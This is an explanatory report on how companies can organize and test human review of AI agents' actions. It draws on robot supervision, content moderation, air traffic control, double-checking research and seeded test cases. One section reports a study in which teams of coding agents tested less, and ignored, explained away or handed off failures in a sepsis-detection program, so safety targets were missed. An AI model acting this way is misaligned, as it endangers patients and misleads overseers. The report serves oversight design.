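In the first experiment, which used six robots, people who saw all the alarms at once turned to robots with a victim in view faster than people who saw only the oldest alarm. Their delays totaled 1,303 seconds per session, compared with 1,548. This difference was unexpected because every failure was equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered.

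In the second experiment, with eight robots, some failures took longer to fix than others. Fixing the quickest first should clear the most failures in a given time, so software that imposed this order should have beaten people choosing for themselves. It didn't:

| Who chose the next failed robot | Failures fixed | Victims missed | False victim marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, from a full list | 17.8 | 15 | 1.1 |
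| Software, quickest repair first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Software, oldest failure first | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

One possible reason is that software can send an operator to an unfamiliar part of the map at a bad moment, so the operator has to work out the situation again. Operators may also have had their own plans and resisted the software's. But their main task was finding victims, and operators who chose among the failed robots themselves missed the most victims that came into view, although the number of victims found did not differ. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring and choosing among failed robots left less attention for the search.

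The subscription company might therefore let reviewers choose cases when they know the agents well, and use software to order the queue when they also have live activity to watch. In approval work, reviewers with free choice may also pick easy cases and leave the hard ones waiting.

Taking the shortest case first would do the same thing. It is better to divide the cost of each minute's delay by the expected review time and take the case with the highest result first. Suppose a suspicious account closure costs $5 for each minute it waits and takes 10 minutes to review, while an address change costs 40 cents a minute and takes 2 minutes. Reviewing the address change first delays the closure by 2 minutes and costs $10, while reviewing the closure first delays the address change by 10 minutes and costs $4. The company won't know these costs exactly, but rough categories may be enough to keep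 a dangerous case from waiting behind a dozen trivial ones.

### Routes and tiers in content moderation

Large content platforms usually divide posts among several pools. They route posts by language, because a moderator has to understand slang and local politics to tell a threat from a joke, and by policy area, with separate teams for subjects such as child abuse and terrorism. Severity affects the order within a queue, so a post about an imminent suicide goes ahead of spam. Meta announced in 2020 that it would rank posts for review by how harmful they might be, how quickly they were spreading and how likely they were to break its rules.

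A moderator who can't decide typically passes the case to a senior colleague or a subject specialist. Many moderators work for contractors, so the next step is often the platform's own staff, who can consult lawyers or the people who wrote the policy. An urgent threat to life may go straight to a team that can contact the police. Very few disputes over Meta's decisions reach its Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

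Each extra route makes a pool smaller. If the subscription company splits 20 equally busy reviewers into four language groups of five, the average wait rises from 19 seconds to 2.8 minutes. If only one reviewer speaks Portuguese and is busy 80 percent of the time, Portuguese cases wait an average of 20 minutes. To cut that wait to 2 minutes, the reviewer would have to be free more than 70 percent of the time. The company could fill that time with other cases the reviewer can interrupt.

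A small rise in the escalation rate can also overload a specialist tier. Suppose generalists escalate 5 percent of the company's 400 checks an hour, and a specialist takes 15 minutes on each. Seven specialists can comfortably handle the resulting five hours of work every hour. If a new fraud scheme raises the escalation rate to 7 percent, all seven are busy all the time and the backlog grows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against setting an escalation percentage without working out how many cases it will send to people.

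Specialists can help absorb such changes if they also do the generalists' work in quiet periods. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of when AI should pass tasks to people, assumes one pool of equally skilled experts but can accommodate tiers if the skills are nested, meaning that a specialist can do everything a generalist can, and more. This is true of a fraud expert who can also approve refunds, but not of a Portuguese speaker and a fraud expert who can't do each other's work.

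Tiers also depend on generalists recognizing which cases are hard. If generalists escalate 80 percent of harmful cases and approve the rest, and specialists correctly judge 90 percent of those they receive, the two tiers stop 72 percent. Specialists who saw every case would stop 90 percent, if the larger workload didn't make them less careful. The company can have specialists check a sample of the cases generalists approved for harmful ones they missed. Specialists can also write rules for the kinds of hard cases that recur, so that generalists can decide them.

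### Air traffic sectors and the Washington collision

Air traffic control uses fixed assignment, but the assignments change with the traffic. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency and one or more controllers. A supervisor can merge neighbouring sectors under one team when traffic is light and split them again as traffic builds. This saves staff at quiet times without making anyone share a busy sector. The weakness is that somebody has to notice in time that a merged sector needs splitting, and the split requires a handover when the controller is already busy.

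The collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, shows what can happen when nobody acts. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. One controller in the tower was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower could staff these as separate positions. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

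The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had 10 aircraft on his frequencies. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller but didn't, because a helicopter left the area. He later told investigators he would have asked if two more had arrived. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft (seven airplanes and five helicopters).

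The tower had enough staff to separate the positions, but the supervisor said afterwards that there had been no need because there was only one helicopter at a time. He had been in the supervisor's position for more than two hours, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert. The tower's procedures specified hours when the positions should normally be separate but left the decision to the supervisor. They included no guidance for controllers on when to ask for relief, and since June 2024 they had not required anyone to record why the positions were combined.

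Some controllers preferred the combined position because they felt it gave them a better picture of the traffic and saved them from coordinating with a colleague. Those benefits are also an argument for letting one reviewer supervise agents that affect one another. Other controllers valued having a second person scanning the traffic and a controller dedicated to helicopters. Combining the positions also didn't give pilots a shared picture, since helicopters and airplanes used different frequencies and their pilots could hear the controller but not each other (Wilson, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

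The NTSB concluded that the tower should have separated the positions, given the volume and complexity of traffic, and that a separate helicopter controller might have given the crew an earlier and more effective warning. But the merged position was only one of several causes. The findings in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begin with a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway approach and a system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. The NTSB recommended that supervisors log each merger involving the local control position and the reason for it, and that they get a tool for assessing risk as conditions change.

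The subscription company will merge assignments too, perhaps at night or when someone is ill. A written limit, such as a maximum number of open requests per reviewer, could automatically trigger splitting them again, so that the company doesn't rely on an overloaded reviewer to ask for help or on a supervisor to notice. The limit should be low enough to leave time for a handover, and the supervisor should have to record a reason for overriding it.

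### How companies divide the review of agents' work

Companies have published little about how they divide this work. Anthropic describes some of its own practice in *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), and much of it resembles fixed assignment. Teams keep rosters of what each person and agent is responsible for. But people and agents also work in shared message threads, so anyone can pick up where a colleague stopped. In a pool, these threads preserve context with little effort, provided people read them.

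One team had some agents score the difficulty of each item in a large backlog that nobody was working on, and had others write code for the easy and medium items. At first, people reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human judgment. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions to them directly. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to group questions and pass on the most important ones, and some limit how much agents do in a day so that people can keep up. Anthropic gives no figures on how many failures these arrangements catch or miss.

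Waymo combines something like a shared pool with a specialist tier. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company says its remote assistants answer requests from the cars but don't continuously watch a particular car or set of cars. An Event Response Team in the United States handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services and following up on collisions. Only that team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found wide variation among driverless-car companies in response times, staff qualifications and the use of overseas staff.

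Recent guidance for AI agents mostly recommends tiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. It also proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level. When requests exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers, rather than expect the same people to work faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that each escalation route needs a named person or role responsible for the final decision. Otherwise, a difficult case can pass between teams without anyone settling it.

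### Choosing an arrangement

A shared pool suits short cases that any trained reviewer can judge from the records on the screen. It is most useful when delay harms customers and requests arrive unevenly. Most of the subscription company's refunds and address changes fit this description. A pool can be smaller than the whole team. Groups of five would cut the average wait from 20 minutes to 2.8, and each reviewer would need to know 50 agents instead of 200. Reviewers in a group could also talk to one another, as the better pairs in Gao and colleagues' pools did.

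Fixed assignment is better for agents whose history takes more than a minute or so to learn, such as the price-plan agent. Agents that pass work to one another should share a reviewer where possible, because a mistake may be visible only to someone who sees both sides of the exchange.

A specialist tier is worth having when a few cases need knowledge that most reviewers lack, and generalists or simple rules can recognize those cases reliably. Account closures and suspected fraud are good candidates. If the warning signs are too subtle for a generalist to notice, the company should send the whole category straight to specialists.

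The company could also combine a pool with fixed assignment by offering each request to the agent's usual reviewer first, then to anyone in the group if that reviewer hasn't opened it within two minutes. Most requests would still go to someone who knows the agent, and the longest waits would be prevented. None of the robot experiments tested such a rule, so the company would have to try different time limits and compare how long requests wait and how many failures reviewers miss.

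Any shared pool needs to keep records by agent rather than by reviewer. When a reviewer opens an agent's refund request, the screen should show that agent's recent refusals and corrections, whoever made them. Otherwise five reviewers could each correct the same agent once in an afternoon without realizing that it had failed five times.

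## When two reviewers check the same agent

In a shared pool or a fixed assignment, one reviewer normally settles each case. For its riskiest actions, such as closing an account, the subscription company might prefer redundant review, in which two or more people check the same work, at the same time or one after the other. High-hazard industries rely heavily on two-person checks, but Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people remain confident in them despite a lack of supporting evidence.

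### What a second reviewer should add

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful actions. If a second reviewer is equally good and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so together they catch 96 percent. In general, n independent reviewers who each catch a share p will together catch

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers use the same reasoning when they install a spare pump. But unlike a pump, a reviewer knows that a colleague is checking too. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that this knowledge breaks the assumption of independence, because people may put in less effort. If sharing the task cuts each reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 60 percent, the pair catches 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent, which is four percentage points more than one reviewer working alone and takes twice the reviewing hours.

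Adding still more people can make checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan, who was writing about guards at nuclear sites. If each added person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable, crews of two or three do better than one person, but large enough crews do worse than one. If reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors when working alone, and that rate drops 15 percentage points with each added colleague, two together catch 88 percent, four catch 82 percent and five catch only 67 percent.

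The reviewers may also miss the same cases, even when both try hard. Suppose three-quarters of harmful actions are plain, and each reviewer catches 95 percent of those. The rest are subtle, and each reviewer catches only 35 percent. The average is still 80 percent, but the second reviewer now adds less, because the cases that the first one missed are mostly subtle. The chance that both miss a case is

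m² + V

where m is the average miss rate and V is the variance of the miss rate from case to case. Here m² is 0.04 and V is 0.0675, so the pair misses nearly 11 percent.

| Reviewers | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| One, working alone | 80% |
| Two, with full effort and unrelated misses | 96% |
| Two, with full effort, when a quarter of cases are subtle | 89% |
| Two, each catching a quarter less, with unrelated misses | 84% |
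| Two, each catching a quarter less, when a quarter of cases are subtle | 80% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Even the 96 percent figure makes the pair look better than it is, because a second reviewer also raises false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2, catches 84 percent of harmful changes and flags 16 percent of harmless ones. If either of two such reviewers can stop a change, they catch 97 percent of harmful changes but flag 29 percent of harmless ones. A single reviewer who loosened their criterion enough to flag the same 29 percent would catch 93 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from raising more alarms, which the company could get without hiring anyone. If both reviewers must object to stop a change, false alarms fall to about 3 percent, but the pair catches only 71 percent of harmful changes, fewer than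 one reviewer alone.

### Loafing and leaving it to others

People in groups can let a failure through in two ways. One is social loafing, in which they may put in too little effort to notice the failure. For example, a reviewer may skim a log because a colleague is reading it too. The other is diffusion of responsibility, in which they feel less obliged to act because others could, so they may notice the failure and still do nothing. For example, a reviewer may see a strange run of refunds on a shared dashboard and assume that somebody has already reported it.

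Social loafing affects mental work as well as physical work. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three thought of 75 percent as many uses for an object as people working alone. Groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. Karau and Williams found in a 1993 meta-analysis that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect a partner to do well, and when their own contribution duplicates someone else's. A routine second check of a reliable colleague's approval could easily meet all of these conditions.

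Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the founding experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students in separate rooms discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. One of the speakers, who was actually a recording, seemed to have an epileptic seizure and begged for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people were listening too. By the time the voice cut out, about two minutes later, 85 percent of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who thought there were four.

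The formula for redundant reviewers gives the victim an 86 percent chance of help from two listeners who each help 62 percent of the time, and an 84 percent chance from five who each help 31 percent of the time. At that point the victim would have been no better off with five listeners than with one. Earlier in the seizure, five listeners were worse than one. After 45 seconds, about half the lone listeners had gone for help, but nobody who believed four others were listening had.

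Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané suggest that the presence of others spreads both the duty to help and the blame for not helping. Because the students couldn't hear what the others were doing, each could also assume that someone else was already dealing with the emergency. A company can easily prevent this assumption by having each alert show who has opened it and what they have done.

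Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognize more quickly, and when the bystanders knew one another. Reviewers usually know their colleagues, which should weaken the effect, but a slow rise in slightly odd refunds does not look like an emergency.

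### Pairs who monitor a machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether a pair checks more than one person working alone. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw readings. Some participants did this alone. Others had a partner at the next workstation who was checking the same diagnoses, and were told that only the pair's combined performance would count.

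People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, or 78 percent. People with a partner checked 85, or 59 percent, a quarter fewer. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, or 87 percent, but this advantage over people working alone could have been due to chance. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a person working alone, and had chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 95 percent. As the session went on, people with partners checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more.

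That experiment measured checking but not detection, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that measured both. Participants again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person.

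The other participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, so a pair did better than one person. This is the most useful result for a company considering redundant review, because it shows that a second reviewer can be worth having. Reviewers need to expect that somebody will find out what each of them caught. The company could, for example, plant known failures among the real cases. The experiments can't show whether that expectation would still motivate people after six months in the job.

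Separating two reviewers prevents one from copying the other's mistake, but it doesn't stop them from loafing. In the 2016 experiment, partners still checked less even though partitions hid their screens from each other and the rules forbade them to talk.

### When the machine misleads both people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or actions without checking them against other evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a wrongful refund that the warning system didn't flag, and a commission error by approving one because the agent recommended it.

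*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had a computerized aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18 because they had to watch the instruments themselves. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew the instruments were always accurate. The aid still improved performance overall because it was usually right.

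In the next experiment, published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues gave a similar aid to 48 pairs and 48 individuals. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as individuals. If the two people in each pair had missed events independently, and either could have raised the alarm, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

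The experiment also compared three kinds of training. The first told people that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, the second told them that they must, and the third explained automation bias and the two errors it causes. People in the third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 and 3.31 in the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error. None of the training reduced omission errors, plausibly because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question, while the screen looks normal when the aid misses a problem. The subscription company should therefore not expect a training course to help reviewers find problems that its warning system misses.

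It is unclear why the second crew member didn't help. Both people had instructions to monitor the flight, but only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Nobody recorded how often each person checked the instruments. The partners may have loafed, both may have trusted the aid, or the co-pilot may have been busy.

### Checking after somebody else

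The second reviewer often starts after the first has finished. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarizes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey that tested this arrangement. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see the first one's results. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. Hiding the first person's results would remove this evidence of accuracy, but the second might still assume that the first was competent.

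Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards, which the students uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. About half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, though the researchers had supplied the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but left out five in the last 80.

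Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area, spent about as long on each image, and rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly. The researchers conclude that the students in the robot group probably looked at the boards less attentively. If this happens to account reviewers, the company won't detect it by recording how long they keep a case open or whether they scroll to the end of the log.

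The study was small, and each person had only five chances to catch a defect the robot had missed. It can't separate loafing from automation bias, because only the students who had a partner saw marks on the boards. Still, the robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who worked with it found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 98 percent. Students working alone found about 80 percent. A company that puts a good automatic filter in front of its reviewers may therefore catch more failures overall, even if the reviewers get worse at finding the ones the filter misses.

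### When a second reader helps

Outside healthcare, there is little evidence that double-checking works. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine quantitative studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Nine studies, most of only fair quality, can't prove that second checks are useless, but they give a company little reason to assume a benefit.

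Breast screening is the best counterexample. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers examine every mammogram. The second reader can catch cancers the first missed, though probably fewer than the redundancy formula predicts, because a faint cancer is hard for both readers to see.

Several features of double reading may help it avoid the laboratory pairs' problems. Each reader examines the whole image and records a verdict under their own name, and screening services can compare readers' recall and detection rates over time. This resembles the condition in which Cymek's pairs expected individual feedback. Disagreements also lead to a further decision, so one reader's doubt isn't lost and doesn't automatically become a recall. Some centres let the second reader see the first one's opinion, which makes the two readings less independent.

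A recent experiment supports keeping the two judgments separate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, and approving an agent's action usually involves analysis. Everyone in the experiment worked in a pair, so it doesn't show whether either kind of double-checking is better than one person checking alone.

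When people review an AI agent's work, their independence also depends on what they read. Two reviewers who never speak to each other will still make the same mistake if both rely on the same false summary. The company could give the first reviewer the agent's summary and have the second start from the customer's message and the payment records. They would then be less likely to miss the same cases, and the formula's prediction would be more accurate.

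### Teams of AI agents

Adding more AI agents as checkers may not avoid these problems, because teams of agents can have similar ones. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

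With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

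In the sepsis task, each coding agent was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it for another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which could have been due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain every gap.

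The researchers tried several remedies. The table gives the results for sepsis, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points | 6% |
| One agent as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
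| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The document set out the safety requirements before work began, and seems to have worked mainly by making every agent more cautious. On the news task, the lead alone helped little, and using the lead and the document together was again the most reliable.

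Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. They tried telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for overall safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager, but neither reliably helped.

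These results come from one company's models and are only loosely comparable to results from people. Cymek's participants duplicated each other's work, whereas the coding agents had separate parts and nobody was assigned to check the whole. People may also loaf because their effort seems unlikely to matter, while Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents hold back because their training teaches them to stay within their instructions. Still, telling everyone that they were responsible wasn't enough for either the agents or Skitka's crews. If the subscription company uses several AI checkers, it should make one of them responsible for the result of the whole account change, and shouldn't treat each additional checker as an independent safeguard. Human reviewers can have the same problem when each approves their own share of refunds and nobody watches the total, so one named person on each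 shift should be responsible for watching it.

### Deciding when to pay for a second reviewer

The company's 9,600 daily checks take 480 hours at three minutes each. A second review would add another 480 hours if it covered every action, but only 24 if it covered 5 percent. It makes sense to reserve the second reviewer for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as account closures, and to hold the action until both people have decided.

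The evidence favours having each reviewer decide without seeing the other's verdict, recording each decision under the reviewer's name, and sending disagreements to a specialist. These steps matter even where the law requires a second person, as the EU's AI Act does for some biometric identifications, because two people may sign off without each doing a full check.

The company should also compare adding a second reviewer with giving the first one more time. The same 24 hours would let one person spend six minutes on each risky action instead of three, with no colleague to rely on. None of these studies tested that choice on AI agents. The company could test it by randomly assigning risky actions to one six-minute review or two three-minute reviews, then auditing both groups for harmful actions that got through.

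## Testing whether reviewers still catch failures

To compare one long review with two short ones, the subscription company has to know how many harmful actions got through, which its own records don't show. If a reviewer misses a wrongful refund, the log shows an approval, just as it does for a proper refund. If reviewers report four failures a day instead of eight, the agents may be failing half as often, or the reviewers may be missing half of the failures they used to catch.

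Complaints reveal some of the failures that reviewers miss. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that a content platform can't estimate its total errors from complaints, because the people who complain aren't a representative sample. But each confirmed complaint is a real error, so the platform can count them to get a minimum. Suppose that in one month the company's reviewers stop 200 harmful changes, and complaints reveal 50 more that they approved. The reviewers caught at most 200 out of 250, or 80 percent. If 1 in 1,000 of the month's 288,000 actions was harmful, there were 288 harmful actions and the reviewers caught 69 percent of them.

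A low complaint count is weak evidence that reviewers are catching failures. Customers rarely complain about refunds they shouldn't have received, and a company can lower the count by making it harder to complain.

### Three ways to find missed failures

A seeded test case is a known failure placed among real work to measure whether reviewers catch it. A specialist takes a past failure, changes the customer's details and records the correct decision. Software then puts the case in the queue in the usual format and blocks the action, so no money moves even if the reviewer approves it. Afterwards the company records the result and tells the reviewer. This measures the catch rate directly, but only for failures that somebody has already thought of.

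Re-reviewing a random sample of approved actions can turn up unfamiliar failures. A specialist judges each action from the original records without seeing the first verdict. Missed failures are rare, though. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers miss a fifth of those, about 1 approved action in 5,000 is a missed failure. Finding ten would take about 50,000 re-reviews, or 2,500 hours at three minutes each. The company can save time by sampling risky actions more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If specialists re-review one account closure in five and one address change in 500, each missed failure they find counts as about five among closures or 500 among address changes.

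The company can also give several reviewers the same cases and compare their decisions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance. Differences can reveal a vague rule or a reviewer who is much stricter than the others, but they don't show who is right.

### False threats in real baggage

Airports have used seeding on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without the false threat; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

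The system records the share of projected threats that each screener catches. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, measured the reliability of this score, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. They used 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener needed about 100 projections for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for an individual, took 214 on average, and 0.9 took 481.

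The number of projections needed to score screeners reliably rose during the study. Screeners were catching more of the projections, and with most scores near the top, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projections, and no screener had seen enough to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90 percent.

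The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in 1,184 tests. A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in their projection score. But screeners caught a larger share of projections than of smuggled items, so the score is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

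It is less clear how much projection improves detection. It should help, because frequent targets with feedback raised detection in the laboratory. But this airport had no comparison group without projections, so its scores may have risen because screeners gained experience and training, or because they recognized images they had seen before.

Projection also can't test some things that covert tests can, such as whether staff find an item when they search a bag by hand. The subscription company could run a similar covert test by having an employee pose as a customer and try to get a refund that breaks the rules. This would test the agent, the filter and the reviewer together.

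### How platforms audit their moderators

Content platforms rely more on checking decisions a second time. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (2020) describes how quality auditors at Facebook's contractors checked moderators' decisions against a general goal of 98 percent accuracy. Moderators also had to choose the right reason from a long menu, so a correct removal still counted as an error if the auditor disagreed about the reason.

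Two former moderators in Dublin said that they lost their jobs after their scores slipped to the mid-90s. Moderators could dispute an auditor's decision, which they called "getting your points back." One moderator in Tampa estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a first score of 94 percent would rise to 98 percent, so the dispute process alone could decide whether someone met the goal. Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong, though. Another former moderator in Tampa described disputes that led to shouting and occasional fist fights, so auditors may have given in to end an argument.

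A single accuracy score is even less useful for reviewers of AI agents, because nearly all the actions they see are harmless and a reviewer who approved everything would score almost perfectly. The company should report the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch separately from the share of harmless actions they refuse.

Labelling test cases in advance can settle some disputes before they affect anyone's score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this method for checking a language model that labels posts. Policy experts label a set of examples, and the model must meet a minimum standard on them before the platform uses its results. People then check a random sample of the model's daily labels, and the platform refreshes the expert-labelled examples to detect changes in the content, the policy or the model. The subscription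 company could test its human reviewers in the same way. If its experts can't agree on a case, they should clarify the rule or leave the case out of individual scores.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

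Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 account changes:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer refuses | 5 | 5 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 cases. Each approves 90 percent, so by chance they would both approve 81 percent and both refuse 1 percent, agreeing on 82 percent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is much lower than the 90 percent raw agreement because each reviewer approved half of the changes that the other refused.

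Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two reviewers. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) applies it to invented data on three reviewers who answered questions about 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.09 on one question and between 0.40 and 0.65 on three others. Such a gap suggests that the question with the low kappa is badly worded. If account reviewers disagree mainly about whether a customer "clearly" asked to cancel, the company should define "clearly" before retraining anyone.

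Kappa can't detect errors that all the reviewers make. If eight of the 85 changes that both reviewers approved were harmful, kappa would still be 0.44. The reviewers may have believed the same false summary or learned the same mistaken rule. An auditor with the same training could repeat the error, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that an audit can then fail without anyone noticing.

Review teams commonly have a third person settle disagreements between two reviewers, but this doesn't catch errors that both reviewers make. In *RSI-Prime* (2026), pairs of people checked quality ratings in 400 records of decisions and agreed on 99.25 percent, with a kappa of 0.87. A third person settled the disagreements, but nobody re-examined the cases on which the pairs had agreed. The company should therefore have a specialist re-check some agreements too.

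### How many seeded cases are enough

If a reviewer misses a share m of failures, the chance of catching all of n seeded cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 5 percent and n is 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A reviewer who catches all 60 has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, a miss rate below 5 percent. In general, a perfect score on n cases shows with the same confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

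One miss raises the number of cases considerably:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company should choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until a reviewer passes, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds. The result also applies only to failures like the seeded ones, so testing a reviewer on 60 wrongful refunds provides little evidence about how well they catch wrongful account closures.

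Testing individual reviewers takes much longer than testing the team. If 1 percent of the queue is seeded cases, a reviewer who handles 160 cases a shift needs about 38 shifts to see 60 seeded cases. The team, which handles 9,600 cases a day, sees 96 a day. In just over four days, the company could measure a team catch rate of 80 percent to within about four percentage points.

Seeding is therefore practical for comparing ways of organizing the work. The company needs about 200 seeded cases under each arrangement, or four days in all, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent. Detecting a rise from 80 to 85 percent would take about 900 cases under each, or 19 days in all.

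### Measuring review before deployment

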